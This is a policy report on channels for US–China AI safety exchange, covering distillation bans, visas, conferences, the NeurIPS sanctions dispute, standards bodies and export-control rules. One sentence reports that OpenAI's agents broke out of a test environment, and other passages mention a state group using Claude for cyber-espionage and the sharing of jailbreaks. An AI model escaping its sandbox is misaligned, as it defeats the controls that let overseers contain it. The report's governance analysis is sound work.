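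The US government has threatened penalties beyond the companies' own bans. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed nobody for it by mid-October. If it listed Moonshot or DeepSeek, an American team would have to treat either one as it now treats Zhipu, which is already on the Entity List.

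### State-linked accounts

Anthropic's main evidence for keeping out users who work for hostile governments is an operation it detected in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The company banned the accounts and alerted the authorities and the victims.

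This attribution also comes from Anthropic itself, but the case shows why the company worries about a single dangerous user as well as the millions of requests that distillation takes.

Later cases involve the military more directly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers had Claude write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan. Anthropic also says that the customer requests Moonshot secretly passed to Claude included one from a user apparently affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, who wanted to analyse video surveillance of a particular person. Banning accounts wouldn't catch that user, who was a Moonshot customer and may not have known that Claude was answering.

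Enforcement isn't aimed only at China. According to ThePrint, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking by a group whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, which is based in Russia.

Restrictions on state-linked users make safety exchange difficult because many of the Chinese institutions best able to test a Western model, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, are close to the state. An American company could find it hard to explain to Congress why it had given a Chinese state laboratory an account, even if it fully trusted the individual researchers there.

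### What a barred developer can't do

Suppose Moonshot's safety team reads in a system card that a new Claude model refuses nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. The team would like to know whether this is true and how Anthropic achieved it. Without access to the model, it can't ask its own questions or repeat Anthropic's test, even if Anthropic publishes the test questions. If Anthropic announces that it has fixed a fault, the team can't check whether the fix works. It also can't realistically enter a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find faults, because that requires using the model.

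The American team can do nearly all of this with Kimi, and can fine-tune it too. As a result, American warnings to China are likely to be better informed than Chinese warnings to America. A Chinese developer that receives a warning also has little to offer in return, and its managers may resent being examined by a company that doesn't allow the same scrutiny.

Chinese researchers can still read Concordia AI's risk results for Western models and test the smaller models that OpenAI and Google have released openly. A Chinese engineer who learned of a fault in Claude could report it by email without an account. But dangerous skills are likely to appear first in the large closed models.

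Even an account might no longer guarantee access. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, start-ups and security researchers, some of whom look for faults in models. In October it said that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic estimates that under 0.1 percent of requests are wrongly blocked, which is less reassuring for safety testers than for ordinary customers because testers' requests are easier to mistake for distillation.

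The agencies suggest that companies secretly give suspected distillers altered answers or pass their requests to a weaker model. If a company mistook a safety researcher for a distiller and did this, the researcher could publish results for a model he hadn't tested.

### Possible exceptions

A neutral tester is probably the best way to give a Chinese developer some access to Claude. The developer would send its questions to an institute in a third country, which would put them to Claude and return scores and a short description of any failures. The developer would never have an account, and scores are nearly useless for distillation. The test would also be small. Five hundred questions asked ten times each make 5,000 exchanges, about 3 percent of the number Anthropic attributed in February to DeepSeek, whose campaign was the smallest of the three.

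One objection is that the developer would have to reveal its test questions to the institute. Another is that scores alone might not persuade its engineers any more than the American team's summary would. Both sides would also have to accept the tester. UK AISI has the skills, but Moonshot may not consider it neutral after it studied Kimi K3 jointly with the US government. An institute in Singapore might be more acceptable. It would need Anthropic's written permission to test on behalf of a barred company, and a promise that Anthropic's safeguards against distillation wouldn't alter the model's answers.

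Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who could do the same job with less preparation by including a few Chinese questions alongside their own. But the companies would have to agree to this, and a Chinese developer would have less reason to trust evaluators who work inside its competitor.

Anthropic could instead invite a Chinese engineer to ask the model a limited number of questions while its own staff watch. This would be the most convincing arrangement for the Chinese developer, because its engineer would see the answers firsthand and could follow up on anything odd. It is also the riskiest for Anthropic, because the Commerce Department could treat a foreigner's use of a model as an export, as it did in June. A lawyer would probably want a licence or a written opinion from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security first.

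In the simplest exchange, neither company needs access to the other's model. Each developer sends the other a set of test questions, runs the set it receives on its own model and returns the results. Neither company has to change its terms of service, though an American lawyer would still have to clear any questions about weapons or hacking. But the Chinese side would have to take the American results on trust, while the American side could check the Chinese results whenever the model's weights are public. To discourage false reporting, a neutral tester could repeat a random tenth of the questions on the closed model, which would need far less access than a full test.

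## Meeting at conferences

Two companies that want to swap test questions need someone on each side to propose it, and people rarely make such a request to strangers. A conference is the easiest place for them to meet. An American safety researcher can attend a Chinese event, where she can easily meet the developers' staff, but her presence may look like a political statement. Both sides can instead travel to a third country, but each may need visas, and the Chinese guest may also need official approval to leave China.

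### Western speakers at Chinese conferences

The best-known example is the June 2023 annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Sam Altman spoke by video as OpenAI's chief executive and asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced AI safe. Chris Olah, a co-founder and employee of Anthropic, spoke about mechanistic interpretability, which is now also part of Tang Jie's safety plan for Zhipu.

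A month later OpenAI stayed away from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. Qu reported in *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week* that local firms and speakers dominated the agenda. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla planned to attend, but Qualcomm was the only American sponsor. The number of American sponsors had been falling since 2019, well before the dispute over distillation began.

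Since then the prominent Western guests in Shanghai have mostly been academics or former executives:

- In July 2024 Yoshua Bengio took part in a safety forum that Concordia AI (2024) hosted there, alongside Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.
- In July 2025 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google two years earlier, came for CnAISDA's plenary. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also spoke at the conference.
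- For July 2026 the city promised nine winners of the Turing Award or Nobel Prize. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) names the computer scientist Richard Sutton as a keynote speaker and Bengio as a speaker on the United Nations' AI work. Sutton once helped lead a DeepMind office in Canada, but he is now best known as an academic.

Less prominent company staff may well have spoken too. Concordia AI counted 107 forums at the 2024 conference, 15 of them on safety or governance, and the press wouldn't have reported on, for example, a Microsoft engineer speaking on one of those panels.

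The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen also attracts American companies such as Microsoft, but mainly to its exhibition. UDN's *世界互聯網大會烏鎮峰會登場 AI、6G、機器人技術成焦點* (2026) reports that the organisers also planned an "AI Wuzhen Dialogue" in November 2026 for technology executives, developers of open models and scientists. The foreign participants interviewed in Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026) include Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a group at the International Telecommunication Union, and Terry Sweetser of APNIC, which manages internet addresses in Asia, but neither works for a company that trains frontier models.

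A speaker's job matters more than their fame, because someone on a company's safety staff can explain what the company would accept and take a message back to the right colleague. Bengio can introduce people to each other, but he can't say what Anthropic would agree to. Schmidt can't commit Google to anything, though he presumably still knows many people there. Probably few of the very distinguished guests who now come to Shanghai could answer a Moonshot engineer's question about how Anthropic tests Claude.

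The heads of Chinese developers may be easier to find at BAAI's conference. In June 2024 the chief executives of four Chinese start-ups, including Moonshot and Zhipu, discussed safety there. Moonshot's chief executive talked about the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", and the head of Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs. But BAAI is on the Entity List, so an American who speaks there should share only published work.

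### The 2026 Shanghai conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai became a more political act in 2026. Premier Li Qiang had opened the conference in the two previous years. Xi Jinping opened it in 2026, in his first appearance there, according to The Next Web's *Xi Jinping will give the keynote at China’s flagship AI summit* (2026). Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia, and the UN secretary-general also addressed the opening ceremony.

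On July 16, the day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement in the city to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. *29 quốc gia bắt tay Trung Quốc lập liên minh AI mới* (VietTimes, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia among them, and reports that Xi presented the organisation in his speech as a main forum for coordinating AI development. No major Western democracy joined. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes China as offering the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Analysts cited in *Trung Quốc kêu gọi lập luật chơi AI toàn cầu* (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026) see it as Beijing's response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains.

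An American executive on the main stage that morning would have looked like a supporter of the new organisation, whatever he said. Xi also criticised American technology restrictions in the speech, and Anthropic wants to tighten those restrictions. A researcher speaking at one of the smaller forums would have run much less risk, because few people outside the room would have noticed. The city presented Bengio as someone who would explain the UN's work, and he had co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, so it was clear that he was there for the UN.

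American companies could also meet governments elsewhere that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the G7 had just brought frontier AI executives together with its leaders in Évian, France. A company that sends its chief executive to Évian and nobody to Shanghai may only be following its customers and its own government, but Chinese hosts could still take it as a snub. Sending a safety researcher to a technical forum would be an easy way to soften it.

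Before accepting an invitation, the speaker should ask for the session's full programme and ask whether the organisers plan to issue a declaration. The 2024 conference published one, the Shanghai Declaration. Part of it opposed the use of AI by hackers and terrorists, which any laboratory could support. But if a company hasn't read the rest in advance, news reports may associate it with a text its own government disagrees with.

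### American visas

If a Chinese engineer comes to America instead, she will normally need a short-term business visa, the B-1, and an interview at an American consulate. Waiting times for the interview vary widely. If the consular officer thinks her work is sensitive, as AI work might be, the application may go to Washington for a security review with no fixed end date.

People often wrongly blame Proclamation 10043 for the difficulty Chinese researchers have in getting to conferences in the United States. The proclamation, which President Trump issued in May 2020, suspends entry for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. A tie can be a past degree, a job or funding. The US government doesn't publish a list of the universities concerned,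 so applicants can't be sure in advance whether the proclamation applies to them.

The proclamation covers student (F) and exchange (J) visas. It doesn't cover the B-1 visa, so it doesn't by itself stop anyone from attending a week-long conference. An officer may still ask about the same university under other rules. The proclamation would matter much more if an American laboratory wanted to host a Chinese researcher for several months.

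The figures on visa refusals are poor. In September 2020 the State Department said it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, but those belonged to students and researchers, not conference visitors. The department publishes refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality but not by profession, so the rates don't show how many AI researchers it turns away.

The best evidence of visa delays comes from conference organisers' advice to participants. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026*, the guidance for one of the largest academic AI conferences, warns people submitting workshop papers not to wait for acceptance before applying for an American visa, because those who wait are "very likely" to get no decision before the conference starts. For its Australian site, NeurIPS recommends applying at least six to eight weeks before travel.

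### Where the large academic conferences meet

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three leading academic conferences on machine learning. Many speakers come from universities, but company researchers also present papers, so a safety team can meet Chinese engineers there without either side arranging anything political. Only one of the conferences' nine main meetings from 2024 to 2026 was in the United States.

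| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Vancouver | Vienna | Vienna |
| 2025 | San Diego, with a second site in Mexico City | Vancouver | Singapore |
| 2026 | Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris | Seoul | Rio de Janeiro |

NeurIPS will be in Europe in 2027 and return to the western United States in 2028, according to its *Future Meetings*. The next two years are therefore likely to be better than 2028 for building contacts at the conference.

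The second site in 2025, Mexico City, was partly a response to American visa problems. A forum post on CSPaper describes it as an official site for about 500 people, with priority for researchers with accepted papers who couldn't get to San Diego. It helped those researchers present their work but did less to help American researchers meet them, because most of the Americans would have been in San Diego.

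The 2026 conference runs from December 6 to 12 in Sydney and from December 9 to 13 in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place for each accepted paper, at the site it assigns to that paper. Authors could state a preference, but when a site fills up, the organisers allocate the remaining places partly at random, taking need into account. They then allow no change of presenter or site. An engineer from Hangzhou who asked for Sydney could in principle be assigned to Atlanta and need an American visa. Two people who plan to meet at NeurIPS therefore need to confirm that they will be in the same city.

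### The dispute over the NeurIPS sanctions rule

Many Chinese researchers considered boycotting NeurIPS in 2026 because of a link in the conference handbook. On March 23 the organisers published submission rules that barred anyone on the US Treasury's sanctions list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), as quoted in Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. But the rules linked to a government search tool that also covers many other lists. Readers concluded that NeurIPS would refuse papers from every organisation in the database. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected.

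In response, on March 25 the China Computer Federation told researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. Two more Chinese societies protested on March 26. Some American academics also objected. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined to review in 2026. On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend.

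NeurIPS reversed the policy later the same day, according to Reuters' Baptista. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said the linked tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal duties.

The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and anyone the organisers reasonably believe represents or is affiliated with one. Being on the Entity List doesn't disqualify an institution, so researchers from Zhipu, Huawei or BAAI can submit papers as long as the Treasury hasn't listed their employer as an SDN. The page wrongly says that the State Department runs the SDN list, a small sign of how unfamiliar conference organisers are with this area of law. The IEEE made a similar mistake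 over Huawei's peer reviewers in 2019.

Even the corrected rule may be stricter than sanctions law requires. It treats peer review as a service that NeurIPS cannot legally provide to an SDN. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury clarified in 2004 that it permits ordinary peer review and copy-editing for sanctioned parties, but might not permit rewriting or co-authoring a paper. However, that ruling arose from a question about authors in Iran, and the Treasury may be stricter with people it has listed by name, so NeurIPS had reason to be careful. The issue affects few AI developers.

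The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) kept its position after the apology. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported that CAST would no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) is narrower, barring applicants for CAST's own projects from listing such papers as representative achievements. CAST still accepts that the papers have academic influence if a Chinese society evaluates them fairly.

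The career risk nevertheless worried people. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared others would consider it "politically incorrect". It is unclear how many stayed away. Some links remain, as the organising committee still includes a Peking University tutorial chair and an Ant Group chair for the evaluations and datasets track. The Ant Group chair is a useful contact because the track covers how to test models.

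China can also offer its researchers conferences at home. The Wire China reports that CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences after the dispute to discuss making them more competitive. In June, Yicai's *Over 300 AI Products to Make Their Global Debut at WAIC* (2026) reported that the Shanghai conference would host a high-level academic AI conference for the first time, though the organisers may have planned it before March. If many Chinese researchers move to such events, Western safety teams will have to travel to China to meet them. The move would also be a considerable loss for NeurIPS, where Chinese papers outnumbered American ones in 2025 and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

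The boycott probably matters less to company engineers than to professors. An engineer at Moonshot doesn't depend on CAST's grants and may care more about getting permission to travel. A team that hopes to meet Moonshot engineers at NeurIPS should ask whether they are attending before assuming that they have stayed away for political reasons.

### Third countries

Singapore is probably the most convenient meeting place outside the academic conferences. Chinese and American citizens can both visit briefly without a visa, and several hosts already bring the two sides together. Concordia AI held a small event, *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*, during Singapore's AI Research Week with support from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. In December 2024 the National University of Singapore ran an AI governance forum with Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and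 Technology. The forum had 53 panellists and included people from industry.

The UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva attracts more senior people. Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* describes a 2025 panel there, chaired by a policy executive from Amazon Web Services. The panellists included Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. According to an account in Communications of the ACM, Meserole was on another panel with Coco Zhou, a senior vice president of a Chinese company. These people could help a safety team find the right engineer, but none of them appears to train models or decide when to release one.

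A third country removes some visa problems, but the American and Chinese rules on what each side may share still apply there.

### Open session, side workshop or private talk?

| Format | Who hears | What a safety team can bring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open session | Anyone, including journalists | Published results and methods | Nobody can discuss a fault that isn't public |
| Side workshop | A few dozen specialists | Published tests, or a paper the team intends to publish | It takes months to arrange; closed sessions raise the problem of deemed exports |
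| Private talk | Two to four people | The news that the team has a finding, and perhaps the two-page summary | It leaves no record unless someone writes one |

The team in the case should talk privately, since a public talk would also reach people who want the dangerous help. Open sessions are more useful earlier, when they can help a researcher become known. A Chinese engineer who has watched a researcher present a careful paper on fine-tuning attacks has a reason to open that researcher's email a year later.

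A workshop is best for a problem that many developers share, such as how to test whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, limited each workshop to eight organisers, and announced the results in August for meetings in December. A rented room near the conference centre needs no approval and can hold twenty people, but what speakers say at a closed meeting doesn't count as published under export law.

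Conferences are usually too infrequent for delivering an urgent warning, but sometimes one happens at the right time. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users the day before the 2026 Shanghai conference began, and eleven days before it planned to publish the weights. A researcher who was in Shanghai until the conference closed on July 20 could have asked Concordia AI or an acquaintance for an introduction and still had a week left before the planned release. Without any contacts in the city, she would probably have spent those days looking for someone willing to talk.

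### What to clear beforehand

Besides the slides, the lawyers should see a list of likely questions and the names and employers, including any second jobs, of everyone at a private meeting.

Taking a laptop with the safeguard classifier's code on it to Shanghai can count as an export, even if nobody there opens the file. Taking a laptop that holds only the slides avoids this risk and also protects the laboratory's other secrets.

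Chinese guests need an early, low-key invitation that gives the dates, the subject and the other participants, since they may have to show it to their manager, a visa officer and a Chinese official. An invitation to discuss "Methods for testing open-weight models" will be approved more easily than one for a "US–China dialogue on catastrophic risk", and the first title describes the work better.

Both sides should agree on publicity before anyone travels. If one expects a joint photograph and the other expects nobody to mention the meeting, the first press release is likely to end the contact. Many policy meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. That suits a discussion of opinions, but a company that plans to describe a fault in a named model needs a stricter promise, because a listener could tell others about the fault without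 breaking the rule.

### Signs that a meeting produced nothing

A joint statement is a poor measure of success. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five red lines for AI, including deception and copying itself without permission. Agreeing on the text was an achievement, but the scientists couldn't bind any developer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University produced matching glossaries of AI terms in English and Chinese, a more modest result, but one that an engineer writing a warning could use.

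A company meeting fails in much the same ways as a weak intermediary. Staff come home without the name of anyone they could write to about a fault, or with only an invitation to next year's event. Warm speeches about shared risks don't show that a meeting succeeded, because people also give them at meetings that fail.

Silence after a meeting is weak evidence of whether the two sides can reach each other. The easiest way to check is to write within a week to a Chinese engineer who attended, attach something harmless, such as a published paper on the meeting's subject, and ask whether she is the right person to receive such material. A one-line reply that names a colleague on the model team is more useful than the meeting's official summary. If two such messages get no answer, the Western team should look for another contact before it has anything urgent to send.

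## Meeting in standards committees and industry safety bodies

Standards committees keep engineers in touch because the same people meet several times a year until they agree on a document, whereas contacts made at a conference fade if neither person has a reason to write again. Committee work is slow and most of it becomes public, so it is useless for an urgent warning about a fault in one model but quite good for agreeing on how to test models for that kind of fault.

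### How SC 42 makes a standard

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards for most industries. Its members are countries, so companies have no vote. The American National Standards Institute votes for the United States, the Standardization Administration of China for China, and the British Standards Institution for the United Kingdom. To take part, a laboratory nominates an employee to the national committee that follows SC 42, and that committee can send that person to an international working group as an expert.

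A standard usually takes about three years and goes through five stages:

1. A national body proposes a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and at least five promise to supply experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. Experts sit there in a personal capacity, so an engineer from Alibaba and one from Microsoft can argue about a definition without speaking for their governments.
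3. The national bodies comment on the draft, and the experts revise it.
4. The national bodies vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the experts have made technical changes since that vote, the countries vote once more. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

SC 42's published standards include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how a company manages its AI work. Engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco can both use the definitions. But the three standards mostly cover procedure, and none sets a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon or explains how to check whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate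 reveals roughly as little as one from CAICT about the fault in the case.

A project on testing models after fine-tuning would fill one of those gaps. Chinese experts might find it easier to support if it came from the British Standards Institution, which joined CAICT and Ant Group in their 2025 safety initiative for open-source models, as City News Service reported.

People in standards work generally know which country a proposal comes from but not which companies the participants work for, according to the Federal Register notice in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last revised its rules on such work. A safety team that wants to meet staff from Chinese developers should therefore ask its own national committee for their names before sending anyone.

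Governments are the full members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, although companies can join its technical work. The ITU is more useful for learning what governments may require than for discussing a model in detail. The IEEE lets individual engineers join many of its standards projects directly, which makes it easier for a small safety team to take part. Its treatment of Huawei's peer reviewers, however, showed how nervous a US Entity List designation can make an institution.

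### The foundations behind agent protocols

Western and Chinese developers now work together most visibly on software for AI agents. Agents need an agreed way to connect to databases, websites and other tools, and to each other. Anthropic wrote the Model Context Protocol to connect agents to tools, and in December 2025 gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation. OpenAI, another founder, describes the foundation as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many widely used open-source projects.

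All eight companies in the Agentic AI Foundation's top tier at its launch were American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (DBTA, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*). Chinese companies soon joined at the next level. Huawei and Lenovo became Gold members in February 2026, when France's Mistral joined at the Silver level (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba followed in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). By then the foundation had 247 members, up from 146 in February.

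Four weeks after Alibaba joined the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic accused the company of distilling Claude. Neither company appears to have left the foundation. On October 22 it announced four new projects, with contributions from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Alibaba's project is OpenSandbox, which Aigazine describes as an isolated space where agents can run code, browse the web and train without touching the rest of a company's systems.

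This is closer to real safety exchange than most conference speeches are. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, so American laboratories have an obvious interest in the subject. If an American engineer fixes a security flaw in OpenSandbox, Alibaba gets the fix too. But an Alibaba engineer who finds a flaw in another company's project would be in much the same position as Chen Zhaojun was with Log4j, and would have good reason to tell China's industry ministry before, or at the same time as, the foundation.

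The foundation's events are also a way to find contacts at Chinese companies. In July, speakers from Ant Group, Alibaba, ZTE and Huawei spoke at a community meeting in Shanghai, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Three judgments from AI Native Shanghai* (2026). Members met there again on September 5 to discuss subjects including safety. The programme for a meetup that day, in allai.events' *Agentic AI Shanghai Meetup*, lists the foundation's executive director and Tang Feihu, who works in developer relations at Moonshot. Tang may have no say over model releases, but a safety team with no contacts at Moonshot could ask him who does.

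Three days later, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the chip designer Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after a software library that many laboratories use to build and train models (Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026)). The members share tools for making models, so joining helps the companies get to know one another but has less to do with safety.

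### The US exemption for standards work

Huawei's membership would worry an American laboratory's lawyers if every technical discussion with a company on the Entity List needed a licence. The US government has had to deal with this problem since it listed Huawei in May 2019, because Huawei was already taking part in standards bodies across the telecoms industry.

Six days after the listing took effect, BIS issued a temporary licence that allowed American companies to keep working on 5G standards with Huawei. In June 2020 it replaced this with a narrow permanent rule. American companies could release some technology to Huawei and 114 affiliates without a licence in order to develop or revise a standard, but disclosures for commercial purposes remained subject to export controls, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2020) explained.

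Even under the narrow rule, American companies stopped sharing information in some standards bodies because other listed companies were present, and the bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. In September 2022, BIS extended the rule to everyone it had listed under the main Entity List provision. By then it had added more than 400 organisations under other provisions, so companies still had to check who was attending. One organisation told BIS that it expected its legal department to forbid participation in any meeting a listed party might attend.

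In July 2024 BIS went further and took qualifying releases out of the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) altogether. It reasoned that losing influence over international standards would harm national security far more than letting listed companies see some "low-level" technology. The exclusion sits beside the one for patents in BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*, and a release has to meet three conditions:

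- Its purpose is to develop, revise, interpret or apply a standard. This includes checking whether a product meets one.
- The technology or software is EAR99, or is on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, or falls into certain encryption categories. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* adds some satellite and spacecraft items.
- The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

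A standards body may charge for the finished document or limit it to members, as long as any interested person can pay or join. The participants don't have to publish everything they show each other while working on it. The Linux Foundation suggests keeping clear records, such as minutes, to show that they meant to publish the result.

The rule depends on the activity, not the type of organisation, so an informal group of laboratories could use it. A private committee that never intended to publish anything could not.

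It is less certain whether the exclusion covers disclosures of security flaws. One organisation told BIS that limits on sharing denied it the chance to receive news of cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, and another warned that listed companies, many of them large, might withhold the flaws they found. The Linux Foundation infers from BIS's reply that a disclosure counts as standards work if the flaw is related to a standard. It takes the same view of "plugfests", private sessions where competitors connect their unreleased products to see whether they work together. Both readings are reasonable, but neither activity is named in the rule, and BIS rejected a request to cover everything that happens inside a recognised standards body.

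### What a laboratory could show Zhipu

Suppose an American laboratory, Zhipu and several others form a group to write a public standard for testing whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. They need to agree on how many training examples the tester uses, how much computing power the tester may use, which questions to ask, and how to score the answers.

The laboratory could bring its unpublished scoring code to the group, if the code is EAR99, and explain it to Zhipu's engineers. Doing so outside the group would require a licence. The laboratory could also bring its safeguard classifier if the group needed one to mark answers as safe or dangerous, though managers might still refuse for commercial reasons.

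Real questions and answers about a pathogen, and some material on intrusion software, may contain technology that BIS controls for reasons other than terrorism. That technology couldn't be shared, so the group would have to use harmless substitutes. The weights of the most advanced closed models have their own entry on the control list and couldn't be shared either.

The exclusion also wouldn't cover a private call in which the laboratory helps Zhipu repair GLM-5.3, because a standard is meant for common and repeated use and the call would serve one company's product. A lawyer would be suspicious if the group had no draft after a year but its members had exchanged a lot of code.

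The exclusion does not affect the Treasury's sanctions list, and Zhipu's engineers would still be subject to Chinese rules on vulnerabilities and data. But for general methods, the exclusion removes most of the difference between Zhipu and an unlisted developer, so the Entity List is a poor reason to leave Zhipu out of a standards group.

### China's own standards committee

In December 2024 China's industry ministry set up its first committee to write industry standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). The committee is separate from TC260, the cybersecurity committee behind Framework 3.0.

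MIIT's AI-standardization committee has 41 members from companies, universities and research institutes. MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024) names Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and the three main telecoms operators. Its list is partial and doesn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. The committee's subjects include large models, testing and AI risk, so its standards could determine what Chinese companies measure before a release.

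Article 15 of China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, gives foreign-invested enterprises the right to take part in standards work on equal terms. That doesn't guarantee any company a seat on this committee, and all the companies MLex names are Chinese. A company with a Chinese subsidiary, such as Microsoft, could at least ask to join a drafting group. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so they have little reason to own a subsidiary there and would probably have to wait to comment on a public draft.

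Even Microsoft would value the committee mainly for an early view of Chinese test requirements. The ministry oversees the committee, so an American company should assume that officials can read whatever its employee submits.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum already exchanges the kind of information that the safety team wants to send to China. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Chinese developer is known to belong. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

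- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as news of who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- capabilities that could cause great harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

A year after the signing, members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on requests that could serve either research or an attack, and to build related test data. It says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. These are the Forum's own claims, and it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information.

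In its issue brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary information sharing from reporting an incident and from responding to one. It describes this sharing as often informal and continuous, such as when a company briefs a government agency on early red-teaming results. The brief also calls for clearer legal protections for companies that share, which suggests that lawyers discourage exchange even among American firms.

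In this case, a team at a member company could probably tell the other members about the Chinese model's fault, since ways around safeguards are the first item in the agreement. That could help them look for the same weakness in their own open models. But the model's developer, which has the most reason to know, would not hear about it.

This may change slightly. The Forum's February update announced a plan to try sharing with companies outside its membership, "starting with other frontier AI companies". The wording neither mentions nor excludes Chinese developers, but a European company such as Mistral would be a much easier first choice.

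### What each body can carry

| Body | Who can meet there | What it can carry | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National experts, some of them company staff | Definitions and test methods | News of a fault in a named model |
| ITU | Governments and companies | Broad requirements and officials' concerns | Detailed work on one developer's safeguards |
| IEEE | Individual engineers and companies | Test methods, with no need for a national delegation | Confidential results |
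| Agentic AI Foundation | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, among others | Code, and repairs to shared agent software | Tests of a member's own models |
| China's ministry committee | Chinese companies and researchers | Early signs of what Chinese tests will require | Anything the sender wants to keep from the ministry |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading American developers | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | A warning to a Chinese developer |

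The Forum is the only one of the six that regularly handles unpublished findings about models, and the only one with no known Chinese members. The others can admit both Western and Chinese members fairly easily because most of what they produce is public.

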